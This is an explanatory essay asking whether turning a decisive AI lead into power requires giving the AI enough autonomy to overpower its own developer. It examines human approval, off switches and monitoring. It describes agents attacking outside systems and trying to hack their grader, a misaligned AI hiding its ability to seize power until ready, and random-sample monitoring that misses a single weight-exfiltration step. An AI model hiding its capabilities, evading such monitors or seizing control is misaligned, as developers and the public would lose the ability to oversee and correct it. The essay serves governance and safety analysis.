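# Whether using a decisive AI advantage requires granting the AI the autonomy to seize it

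## Decisive advantage, autonomy and who ends up holding power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could follow if people build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds them at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term is now commonly used for what the winner of a race to build such AI would gain. On this view, a company, state or coalition that got far enough ahead could use its AI to disarm its rivals, outproduce them or persuade them to submit.

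Some researchers doubt that the builders of the most advanced AI could turn their lead into power for themselves. They argue that a confined AI changes nothing in the outside world, so its builders would have to let it act on its own in many places, with control of money and machines, and that such an AI could overpower them as well as their rivals. Proposed ways to avoid this include asking the AI only for advice or for one decisive piece of technology, and keeping people in charge of everything else. The disagreement is about how much freedom an AI needs at each step from a lead in the laboratory to power over rivals.

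### Whose advantage it is

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what it is sufficient to achieve, without specifying who holds it. He mostly wrote of it as held by a project, meaning the company, state or coalition that builds and runs the leading AI, rather than by the AI itself. He thought a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but added that the power would lie more immediately in the system, which might assert itself against the project and everyone else. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), quotes the same definition with "[an AI]" inserted as the holder.

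An AI that plans and acts might end up in power itself, which was never a possibility with earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and Bostrom treats this as a possible case of a decisive military advantage that its holder never used to take over the world. The advantage may not have been decisive, and readers commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, disagreed about whether a few bombs could have subdued the Soviet Union.

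Grace also points out that a project's AI could become dominant without the project gaining power, because the people who make decisions for the project may not be the people who make decisions for the AI. Suppose the project sells versions of its system to many organisations, each adjusted to the buyer's goals. Its AI would then be everywhere, but the customers would hold the power instead of the project.

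### What autonomy consists of

An AI system's autonomy is what it may do without asking, and it has three parts. Independence of action is how far the system chooses and carries out steps without a person's approval. Breadth of deployment is how many places it works in and what kinds of work it does. Command of resources is the money, computers, accounts, factories or weapons it can use.

People can grant independence and resources separately, as they do with employees. The owner of a chain of forty shops may give a manager independence without resources by letting them set prices, hire staff and pick suppliers without telephoning, but not sign cheques or contracts. Or the owner may hand over the company chequebook with a list of the bills to pay, which grants resources without much independence. Either arrangement can cover one shop or all forty. Neither is determined by talent, since a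 mediocre manager may have more signing authority than a brilliant one.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same kind of distinction for software. They compare an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without user oversight with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. They consider the calculator agent more autonomous, because they define autonomy as the extent to which designers let a system run without its user, and treat tools as part of "agency" instead. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also uses "autonomy" to mean only independence of action. The wider sense is more useful for questions about power, since an AI that makes all its own decisions is no threat to an army if it has nothing under its command.

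The nearest published match to the wider sense comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They distinguish a system's deployment context, its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions. A system can have an affordance without the matching permission, or the reverse. It may, for example, have the technical access to read a social media site but lack permission to post. Their treatment of context also shows why breadth can't be measured just by counting copies. An AI that transliterates old documents in a military archive and an AI that works in a targeting system are both "deployed in the military", but the consequences if something goes wrong are very different.

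A capable AI need not be autonomous. Feng and colleagues note that a highly capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's capability informs but doesn't determine how much autonomy people allow it. So a project could in principle own the best AI in the world and give it very little autonomy. Developers and users may still choose to give it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions between people and AI agents, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer than before.

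It is harder to limit an AI's influence than to limit what it is permitted to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The recommender could still have a large effect, though it looks harmless at first. They rate AI systems from 0 to 5 by how much effect they can have, and a system with sweeping influence exerted only through human intermediaries gets a 4, while one with minor direct control over physical objects gets a 3. They call the numbers rough heuristics, but the ordering seems right, and it means that preventing an AI from acting directly does not by itself make it weak.

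### What close control means

Under close control, the opposite arrangement, people approve each consequential action and can stop the system, which holds no standing resources. In the shop chain, the manager would draft every order for the owner to sign and have no company account, and the owner could dismiss the manager on the spot. Close control sets no fixed cap on breadth, but each additional copy of the system adds more actions to approve, so the supply of competent approvers limits breadth in practice.

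The approval condition resembles the middle level of a five-level scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), where a system may carry out a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent external check has confirmed it. Close control is a little stricter because it requires a person's approval, while the scale's external check might be another AI.

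Human approval can also stop limiting an AI while still being formally required. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. He calls such a system confined but effectively in control. Close control therefore needs approvers who can understand what they approve and who sometimes refuse.

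The power to stop the system has to be real too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares an economy that has come to depend on AI with one that depends on its power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. An off switch that ruins whoever uses it gives the project little control. When people can no longer constrain, correct or stop a system in any way that matters, they have suffered a *loss of control*. (Published definitions vary. Stix and colleagues found that some imply there is no clear way back and others don't.)

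### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument against the prize runs as follows.

1. Superior AI is not yet power. A project with far better AI than its rivals gains nothing over them until it turns that lead into something they cannot resist.
2. That step, *conversion*, needs autonomy. The AI must act independently, in many places, with resources at its command.
3. The autonomy that suffices against rivals also suffices against the project.
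4. An AI outside the project's control would use its autonomy against the project.
5. So a project cannot dominate its rivals without giving its AI the means to dominate the project.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Grace observes that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies, as usually happens with new technology. In a guest contribution to the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano goes further and doubts that a small group would get such an advantage. He estimates that a team with a $1 billion budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be equivalent to an ordinary effort costing $10 trillion, which he concedes is still only a modest share of world output.

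The multiple has shrunk since 2014 because AI budgets have grown so much. A project that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold rise to reach the same figure. But Christiano's explanation of why groups usually sell or lease a new technology still applies. The technology becomes more useful as it is deployed more widely, so a project that keeps a productivity gain inside its laboratory won't outproduce anyone.

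Premise 2 doesn't specify how much autonomy the AI must be given. Almost any use of AI involves some autonomy, if only permission to run a calculation unsupervised, and premise 2 is trivially true if that is all it means. Premise 3 concerns enough autonomy to defeat a hostile state, so the two premises connect only if conversion requires that much. The AI's authority may matter more than its intelligence. Sotala remarks that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence, so a modest system in command of a dangerous resource could be a greater threat to its owners than a brilliant system that controls nothing of the kind.

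In a version of premise 3 addressed to governments, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The premise is plausible but not obvious, because a project has knowledge of its own AI and ways of acting on it that no rival has.

Premise 4 depends on whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended. An AI that wanted exactly what the project wanted would have no reason to turn on it. Stix and colleagues would add malfunction as a second possible trigger, and they think occasional malfunctions would remain even if someone solved misalignment. That is a good reason to fear accidents but a weaker reason to fear a takeover, because overpowering a project and keeping power seems to require sustained, purposeful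 work, which a system that has merely broken down is unlikely to manage.

The conclusion, step 5, is about what the AI would have the means to do, so it follows from premises 1 to 3 whatever the AI wants. Premise 4 gives the reason to think those means are dangerous. Someone who thinks misalignment very unlikely can accept step 5 without worrying, much as a country can accept that its army would be able to stage a coup. Most of what follows concerns premises 2 and 3, where the dispute is about how an AI lead becomes power and what that requires.

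### Three readings of "requires"

People who agree that dominance requires AI autonomy may still be making quite different claims.

The strict claim is that a project cannot use a decisive AI advantage without giving the AI the autonomy to seize it. One workable counterexample would refute this. Suppose a project asks its AI to design a missile defence, human engineers check the design, and ordinary factories build it. If the defence made the project's rivals helpless, the project would have used its advantage without the AI taking any action itself. Bostrom's oracle, which only answers questions, and his genie, which carries out one command and then waits, are attempts at this sort of arrangement, unlike his sovereign, which acts on its own over the long term.

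On a competitive reading, a project could use a decisive advantage without giving its AI autonomy, but it would lose to a rival that granted it. A project that checks every design and signs every order might succeed eventually, but a rival that lets its AI act without these checks would succeed sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that once AI-managed operations speed up competition between armed forces or companies, everyone needs more AI to keep up, and people lose control through many small decisions that each looked sensible. Stix and colleagues expect winner-takes-all competition to push developers to give AI more autonomy for similar reasons.

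This reading fits awkwardly with the idea of a decisive lead, because the further ahead a project is, the more time it has for approvals. It is uncertain how much time that would be. Grace notes that in the historical technology races Bostrom collected, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. A few years might be enough to build something large under human supervision, but a few months probably would not be.

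The remaining possibility is that other ways exist and even survive competition, but yield less power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes the pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage, but suggests that a project might be much safer aiming at one specific strategic capability than building superintelligence first and then deciding how to use it. A narrow capability might protect a country from attack, or delay a rival's programme by some years, without bringing anyone close to ruling the world. Since Bostrom's definition requires complete domination, premise 2 could then be true of a decisive strategic advantage but false of most of what a government would want from its AI.

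Evidence for one reading often doesn't support another. If generals under pressure hand decisions to machines, that supports the competitive reading but has no bearing on the strict one. A demonstration that some closely controlled AI could design a superb weapon would count against the strict reading, but it would do little to show whether the AI's owner could build and field the weapon before a less careful rival did.

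## Whether power over rivals implies power over the developer

Two 2024 essays, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, brought the case for seeking a decisive AI advantage to a wide audience. Both men wanted the United States and its allies to build the strongest AI before China did and to turn it into military superiority. Their plans work only if the AI stays under its builders' control. Premise 3 casts doubt on whether it would, because under that premise the autonomy an AI needs to defeat rivals is also enough for it to defeat the project.

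### The case for seeking the advantage

Aschenbrenner set out his reasons in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and expected its owners to dominate everyone else completely. Billions of automated scientists would advance a country's military technology by decades in a few years, and robot factories would build the results in huge numbers. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival.

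Aschenbrenner knew that people might fail to control such systems, and he saw this as another reason to want a long lead. A country could stop for six months to work on safety if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, points out that his plan for a government-run project depends on AI remaining controllable, and says that research on deceptive behaviour in AI has since weakened his grounds for optimism.

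Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was more specific about how a lead in AI would turn into power. Mateusz quotes the plan in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. A coalition of democracies would get ahead, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until the remaining holdouts were better off giving up competing. Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991".

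By November 2026, Amodei still had the same aim but wanted to pursue it more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still held that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now proposed legislation that would include outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had warned that AI that helps build its successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

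The commentator Stefan Bauschard agreed in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he saw a contradiction in assuming both that AI will become powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength, and that the United States will still control it.

### A system that can beat every army

Katzke and Futerman had already made an argument about that question. They grant the advocates' main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and work out what that assumption implies about control.

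The argument begins with how bad a loss of control would be. An uncontrolled system would threaten its own builder "by definition", because the builder's army is one of the armies it could beat.

Katzke and Futerman then consider how likely a loss of control would be. Unlike nuclear weapons, a superintelligence could act without people operating it. They regard this as a key part of its military value, so they expect a state that wants a decisive advantage to build an agent that pursues goals. The state would have to specify the right goals, and training would have to instil them accurately. If either went wrong, a sufficiently intelligent agent might seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal.

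A decisive advantage is more likely to come from a sudden leap than from a slow advance, and a sudden leap makes the AI harder to control. To be decisive, a system must be ahead of the other side's soldiers and AI, and ahead of any plausible alliance of rivals. A slow advance would rarely get a state that far, because rivals would see where the contest was heading in time to sabotage or attack the project, and new techniques would spread across borders before the leader pulled away. A sudden leap could happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up the next. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on another that was many times more capable, and people would have little time to invent new ones. A race also draws money and staff away from control research.

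Aschenbrenner would answer that a state with a long enough lead can pause partway through the leap. This is a fair reply if the lead is long and rivals leave the project alone. Katzke and Futerman doubt that rivals would, because a rival that believes it is about to lose permanently has a strong reason to act during the pause.

Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on the likelihood of losing control. They argue only that it is much higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. In their summary, however, they call the probability high, which their reasoning doesn't support. If a slow programme had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control, a fast one could be ten times as risky and still keep control 99 times in 100. Someone who thinks control is easy can therefore accept every step of their argument and still want to race.

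The claim about severity also does not establish premise 3, which requires that a system able to defeat foreign armies could get past its builders' off switch. As Katzke and Futerman say, an uncontrolled system would be extremely dangerous to its builders, but such a system has already got past the off switch and every other safeguard they had.

The AI also may not be able to overwhelm anyone by itself. The coalition that beat Iraq relied on aircraft, crews, fuel, ports and satellites, none of which could have won the war alone. If an AI plans a campaign and human forces carry it out, the state and the AI together can overwhelm a rival. An AI that then turned on the state would lose those forces. It would be as dangerous to its builders as to their rivals only if it kept them.

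In the late 1440s, the republic of Milan hired the general Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians, then changed sides, besieged Milan and made himself its duke in 1450. He could do this because his soldiers followed him rather than the city that paid them. A brilliant strategist who only advised Milan's own captains might have won the same battles without gaining power over the city, because he would have had no army to turn against it.

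In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher expect advanced AI systems, unlike traditional technology, to have goals of their own. They therefore think that using these systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage "may be a fundamentally flawed strategy". They regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and their doubt will seem weaker to anyone who doesn't. Employees also have goals of their own, but companies still get useful work from them, partly because an employee who turns on the company can usually do only limited damage. Barnett and Scher's doubt is therefore most serious if an AI with the wrong goals could do unlimited damage to its developer, which again depends on premise 3.

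### What a developer can do that a rival cannot

A developer has ways to control its own AI that outsiders lack. It controls the data centres, so it can cut the electricity. It holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can retrain the system, delete it or go back to an earlier version. It can test the system with fake opportunities to misbehave, and it can monitor both its outputs and its internal workings. A foreign general facing the same system in a war can do none of this without first breaking into the data centre or bombing it. So an AI could be strong enough to defeat a rival and still be easy for its developer to stop.

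These advantages would matter most in a case that Aschenbrenner describes. He thinks the first superintelligences might give a decisive advantage even before anyone deploys them broadly, for example by hacking into a rival's armed forces and shutting them down. Every copy could still be in the developer's own buildings at that point. The system would act very independently against the rival, choosing thousands of targets without asking for approval, but one engineer could end the operation by cutting the power. If such an attack is possible and the system leaves no copies of itself in the networks it enters, premise 3 is false in at least one important case.

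The developer is an easier target for the AI than a rival is. The developer's staff read the AI's reports, run its code and act on its advice, while a rival's defenders treat everything that comes from it as hostile. Barnett and Scher class misaligned AI as a form of insider threat. They note that such a system could do harm without copying its weights to the outside world, through its conversations with users, its tasks as an agent and its research for the developer. They also ask how a project could protect its own researchers from manipulation. The AI may have helped to write the software that monitors it, whereas a foreign attacker would have to break into that software.

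Amodei describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it is not evidence that AI systems can overpower a developer. But it makes it harder to believe that an AI dangerous to outsiders would leave the controls on its own behaviour alone.

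Cutting the power also helps only if someone notices the trouble in time and is willing to act, and in a war people may be unwilling. Suppose an AI is halfway through disabling a rival's missiles when an engineer sees something odd in its records. If the engineer stops the AI, the rival may launch the missiles that still work. The ability to stop an AI is most useful when the developer can manage without the AI for a while, which a state cannot do once it has staked its survival on an attack.

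### Copies abroad and on military sites

Most ways of using an AI against a rival would involve running it outside the developer's data centres. The developer's remaining options would then depend on where the copies are.

| Where copies run | Who can cut the power | Who can retrain or delete them | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centres | The developer | The developer | Everything its monitoring covers |
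| Military sites at home | The armed forces | The armed forces, perhaps with the developer's help | Whatever the armed forces share |
| Sites in allied countries | The host country | Whoever has access under the agreement with the host | Whatever the host allows |
| Computers the AI has broken into | The computers' owners, if they notice | Nobody reliably | Little or nothing |

A government that runs its own AI project could make the AI harder to shut down by moving copies to its military bases, even though the same state still owns the switch. Armed forces build equipment to keep working under attack. They give command posts their own generators and spread them over a wide area. They also design drones to carry on when an enemy jams the radio link, which means a drone without a link will carry on even when its owner is trying to tell it to stop.

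The developer could instead build copies that shut themselves down unless they receive a fresh code every hour. It could then stop them by withholding the code, but an enemy could also disable them by jamming the signal for an hour. Keeping every copy in one guarded building has a similar drawback. Katzke and Futerman warn that the centralisation tight security seems to require would leave a project more vulnerable to a single military attack. Because these safeguards also make the AI easier for an enemy to stop, a state that expects to be attacked will be tempted to give up some control.

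The problem is worst with hacking, because the system may need to leave software, or copies of itself, on a rival's machines. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The developer could not switch off those machines by cutting the power in its own buildings.

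The developer's most durable advantage is probably its knowledge of the system. It still has the original model and can run experiments to find out which inputs confuse the model and how it reacts to a threat. An enemy can do the same only if it steals the weights. This knowledge goes out of date if the copies in the field keep learning, and although it would help the developer fight the system, the developer would still have to fight.

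Premise 3 therefore seems false for an AI that runs only in its developer's buildings, under observation, and reaches rivals through connections that people can cut. It is much more plausible for an AI that runs on military bases and foreign networks and commands weapons. Whether the premise is true depends on how the project uses the AI, so it doesn't follow from the AI's strength alone, although the phrase "by definition" suggests that it does.

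### Taking power and delivering it

A project with a decisive advantage would want to disable a rival's army, but it would also want the rival to keep living under terms the project had chosen.

Mateusz argues that a state can be much stronger than its opponent and still fail to get the political outcome it wants. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where it wanted to change the government or help its preferred side win, and Mateusz counts all three wars as abject failures. People who advocate a race for superintelligence seem to want the power to impose their values on other countries permanently and by morally acceptable means. Mateusz thinks no state has ever had that much power. An AI might therefore be able to take over or greatly destabilise civilisation, yet be unable to reliably shift the balance of power towards one country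 without consequences that country would find unacceptable.

Iraq is an awkward example for both sides, because Aschenbrenner also uses it as an example of a decisive victory. In 1991 the coalition set out to drive the Iraqi army from Kuwait, and did so within days of starting the ground war. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and removed the government, but years of fighting followed over what would replace it. Better technology was decisive against the Iraqi army both times, but it was much less useful for getting millions of people to accept a new political order.

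Mateusz's other historical case is weaker. The inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age tools and have violently repelled attempts at contact. But no modern army has tried to subdue the island, and Mateusz concedes that industrialised countries have nothing to gain there. Part of the post is also dated. In early 2025 Mateusz was unsure whether AI could soon speed up AI research enough to produce a decisive lead. By September 2026 Amodei reported that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. The lesson of the three wars doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, though a large enough lead might overcome the difficulties that defeated the United States.

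A state may also decline to use its power. The United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and Mateusz takes this as significant evidence that it would hesitate to attack a China that was catching up in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists similar ways a national project could fail after building superintelligence. The project's leaders might be afraid to use the system because of possible abuses of power, or the measures needed to make the world secure might be too invasive to be politically viable.

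An AI that seized power for itself would not share most of these difficulties. It would have no voters who might tire of a war, no soldiers whose deaths it had to justify, and no need for the people it defeated to accept a constitution or an alliance. Above all, if misaligned, it might use the quickest method, even one that a government would reject. When Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences could be decisive before anyone deploys them broadly, his examples include using drones to threaten every opposing leader and official, along with their families, with death, and using biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. A democratic government would presumably refuse to do either and would have to seek dominance in a more acceptable way, which would probably take longer and require more machines in more places.

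On the other hand, an AI has needs that a state can usually take for granted. It runs on electricity and chips, and until robots can do all the work, it depends on people to run the power stations and replace the hardware. Destabilising civilisation is therefore very different from taking it over, though Mateusz mentions the two together. An AI that brought down the world's governments and their electricity grids would bring itself down too. To stay in power, it would have to keep a large part of the economy running, probably with the help of people who resented it. The United States failed at a similar task in Afghanistan, although the AI would need obedience only from the workers who kept it supplied and could leave the rest of the country ungoverned. So it seems likely, but far from certain, that seizing power is easier than using it on someone else's behalf.

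For a project that grants its AI more autonomy a little at a time, it matters a great deal whether the AI becomes able to seize power before or after the project becomes able to dominate its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that autonomy could be scored from 0 to 100, that the AI could seize power at 40, and that the project could dominate its rivals at 70. At 30 the project is safe but has gained little. At 50 the AI could already overpower the project, which still cannot dominate its rivals. At 70 the project can dominate them, but it is still in danger from its AI. If the two thresholds were reversed, the project could stop at 50, able to dominate its rivals and safe from its AI.

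The developer's home advantages raise the score at which the AI could seize power. A government's scruples and the difficulty of ruling people against their will raise the score at which the project could dominate its rivals. The project can lower the second score by settling for less, such as a secure defence or a stronger negotiating position.

A project would have trouble knowing which order it was in. If it tried to dominate its rivals and failed, it would soon find out. But a misaligned AI that could seize power would have good reason to hide this until it was ready. A project at 50 might see only that its rivals were still holding out and that its AI had behaved well so far, and it could easily take both as reasons to grant the AI more autonomy.

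An AI's power can't be reduced to a single score, because its independence, breadth and resources can vary separately. A project might therefore find a combination that lets the AI defeat the project's rivals but not the project itself. One obvious option is to give the AI wide reach and large resources but have people approve every consequential step.

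## What human approval costs in speed and scale

A rival whose AI doesn't wait for human approval may finish first, so a project could be tempted to loosen its control even if its own AI had never deceived or pressured anyone. The temptation is stronger when approvals take up more of the project's lead.

### The chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

Aguirre thinks people could not keep control of a superintelligence for long, partly because they would be so much slower than it. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful human control as the ability to comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Close control directly provides the ability to override the system and shut it down, but depends on people being able to comprehend it.

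Aguirre illustrates the effect of the difference in speed by imagining a human chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of a rapidly growing company. During a year of the company's work, the executive lives through about a week. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. The staff can't leave a customer or a broken machine waiting that long. Jack Clark recounts in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff find well-meaning ways around the executive and try to transfer as much authority as possible to the company itself, so that it can run at its own speed.

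Aguirre believes people couldn't control even a perfectly aligned AI, because of the gap in speed and complexity between them. He also argues that control is adversarial, so it would set people against something faster and more strategic than they are. Finally, he argues that races between developers and economic pressure to delegate would gradually weaken whatever controls people set up.

He concludes that AI will "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, whereas a tool gives power to its owner. He regards the race to build a superintelligence as self-defeating because the first project to succeed would not control it for long, if at all.

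The story is better evidence that keeping control slows a company down than that control is impossible. The slow executive could instruct the bank to pay nothing without their signature. The company would lose most of its speed, but the executive would still be running it. Heads of large firms see only a tiny fraction of what their staff do, and they stay in charge partly because they control budgets and appointments. Aguirre himself allows that people might be able to control a superintelligence built from formally verified systems (software with mathematically proven properties) if they expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities, which is more a doubt about whether developers will do it than about whether they could.

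AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) also includes a simple objection to the idea that power shifts to superior AI. People own a lot of software that is far better than they are at its job, and it generally doesn't disempower them, even when it makes many decisions. For example, a driver whose navigation program chooses every turn still chooses the destination. The objection is convincing for software that has a narrow job and that its owner can ignore without losing much. It is less convincing if people hand over most decisions in which competence matters, as predicted in the main argument on the same page, because choosing a destination also takes competence.

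### How much delay a lead can pay for

The price of approval depends on how much of the work has to pass through people. Suppose that share is *h*, that people handle it at ordinary human speed, and that the AI does everything else *s* times faster than people would. The speed-up for the whole job is then:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who direct AI agents. The part of the work that needs human judgement doesn't get faster, so it limits the speed of the whole.

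Suppose an AI works 50 times faster than people, as in Aguirre's story, and is given a job that would take people 100 months, such as designing and testing a missile defence.

| Share of the work that passes through people | Speed-up | Time to finish | Delay caused by approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2.0 months | None |
| 1% | 34 | 3.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 5% | 14.5 | 6.9 months | 4.9 months |
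| 10% | 8.5 | 11.8 months | 9.8 months |

Even a small share of work that depends on people causes a long delay, because the AI finishes its own part quickly. If that share is 5%, the AI works for less than two months and spends five months waiting for people.

If a rival starts the same job six months later, with an equally fast AI and no approvals, it finishes in month 8. The project can send 5% of the work through human approval and still finish first, in month 6.9. If the rival starts only three months later, it finishes in month 5 and the project loses. On a job of this size, each percentage point of work sent for approval adds about a month, so a six-month lead leaves time to approve about 6% of the work and a three-month lead about 3%. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for would leave time to approve nearly a quarter.

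On the competitive reading, using a decisive advantage "requires" giving the AI autonomy if a project that keeps close control would lose to a rival that doesn't. In this example, the controlled project loses if it starts with a three-month lead but not if it starts with a six-month lead. Even with the longer lead, it may not achieve dominance, because approvals use up all but about one month of it, and one month may not be enough.

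Making the AI faster hardly changes the delay from approval. At 1,000 times human speed, the AI would finish the job alone in three days, but with 5% approval it would still take just over five months. The AI would be idle for 98% of that time, compared with 72% at 50 times human speed. This makes the waste more obvious, and managers are likely to respond to it.

Real teams of agents also lose time coordinating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a discount for this to Amdahl's formula because agents coordinate in natural language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. If coordination halved the AI's speed, the job would take 4 months without approval and 8.8 months with 5% approval, so approval would still add nearly five months.

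### Ways to approve less

The formula treats human approval as a single queue, but a sensible project would have people review decisions in parallel. If ten people each reviewed a tenth of the decisions at the same time, the five months of waiting would shrink to two weeks and the job would take 2.4 months, so even a three-month lead would be enough. This works for ten separate component designs, but not for a negotiation in which each offer depends on the reply to the last one. Liang's model also implies that larger teams finish sooner without reducing the total human effort, so the project still has to find enough reviewers.

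Liang identifies other ways around the bottleneck. One high-level decision can settle many smaller ones, and a machine can check some results, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. Automatic checks can't replace all human judgement, because someone still has to say what the right result would be. Even if a computer proved that a missile defence would stop every missile of a given type, that wouldn't show that building it was a good idea.

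More reliable AI needs less checking. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep an 80% chance that a stretch of work contains no errors, a person has to check it every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, a check every 223 steps is enough. But this arithmetic assumes errors occur at random. A misaligned AI could behave well at each check and do damage in between, and longer gaps would let it do more.

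Checking a random sample has the same weakness. If people inspect one action in ten, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty forbidden actions, but only a 10% chance of catching a single one. Sampling therefore exposes repeated misbehavior much more reliably than it prevents a carefully chosen betrayal, such as copying the AI's weights to an outside computer, which might take only one action.

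A more promising approach is to require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's study of how people use AI agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If a project could confine approval to that share of its work, the delay in the example would be about three weeks.

But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that users can undo an action only if someone designed the operation in advance to preserve what undoing it requires. In one of its cases, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. An agent with permission only to report would have returned a list of prices.

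Anthropic's figure also comes mostly from office work and programming, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back consequential actions may be impossible, and a campaign to disarm a rival would involve many such actions. Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. For example, an AI might take over one more supplier's account each week. The project could cancel any one of these arrangements, but after two years its staff might no longer know how to run the business without the AI.

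Developers already reduce the number of approvals by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where it can't affect anything else. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. The same reduction would turn 5% into 0.8%. Sandboxing works only if the people who set it up leave no gaps. It helps most with research and design, because turning an AI lead into power over rivals requires acting outside the sandbox.

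*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that effective control doesn't require people to approve every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide some of that control, as long as the people in charge have enough information to recognise a problem and enough time to respond. This conclusion seems right for ordinary uses of AI, but these measures give the system more independence than close control does. The project would be relying on its monitoring to catch an AI that was trying to evade it.

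The easiest way to save time is for people to approve things they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes approval requests that display a command without its effects. Approving an ordinary-looking installation script may authorise whatever code the script contains. A reviewer can approve such a request in two seconds, which makes *h* tiny, but the project then saves time by giving up human control.

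### Why developers might release an AI on purpose

Delay is only one reason to loosen control of an AI. Sotala's post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists several and argues that confining an AI offers no protection if someone chooses to release it. Sotala revised the list in 2018.

Money and competition are the first reasons to put an AI in charge, since a company might run better that way. The risk of malfunctions holds large companies back, but a start-up with less to lose may see their caution as an opportunity. Even large losses don't necessarily stop companies from handing control to software. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, yet financial companies still trust algorithms with enormous sums.

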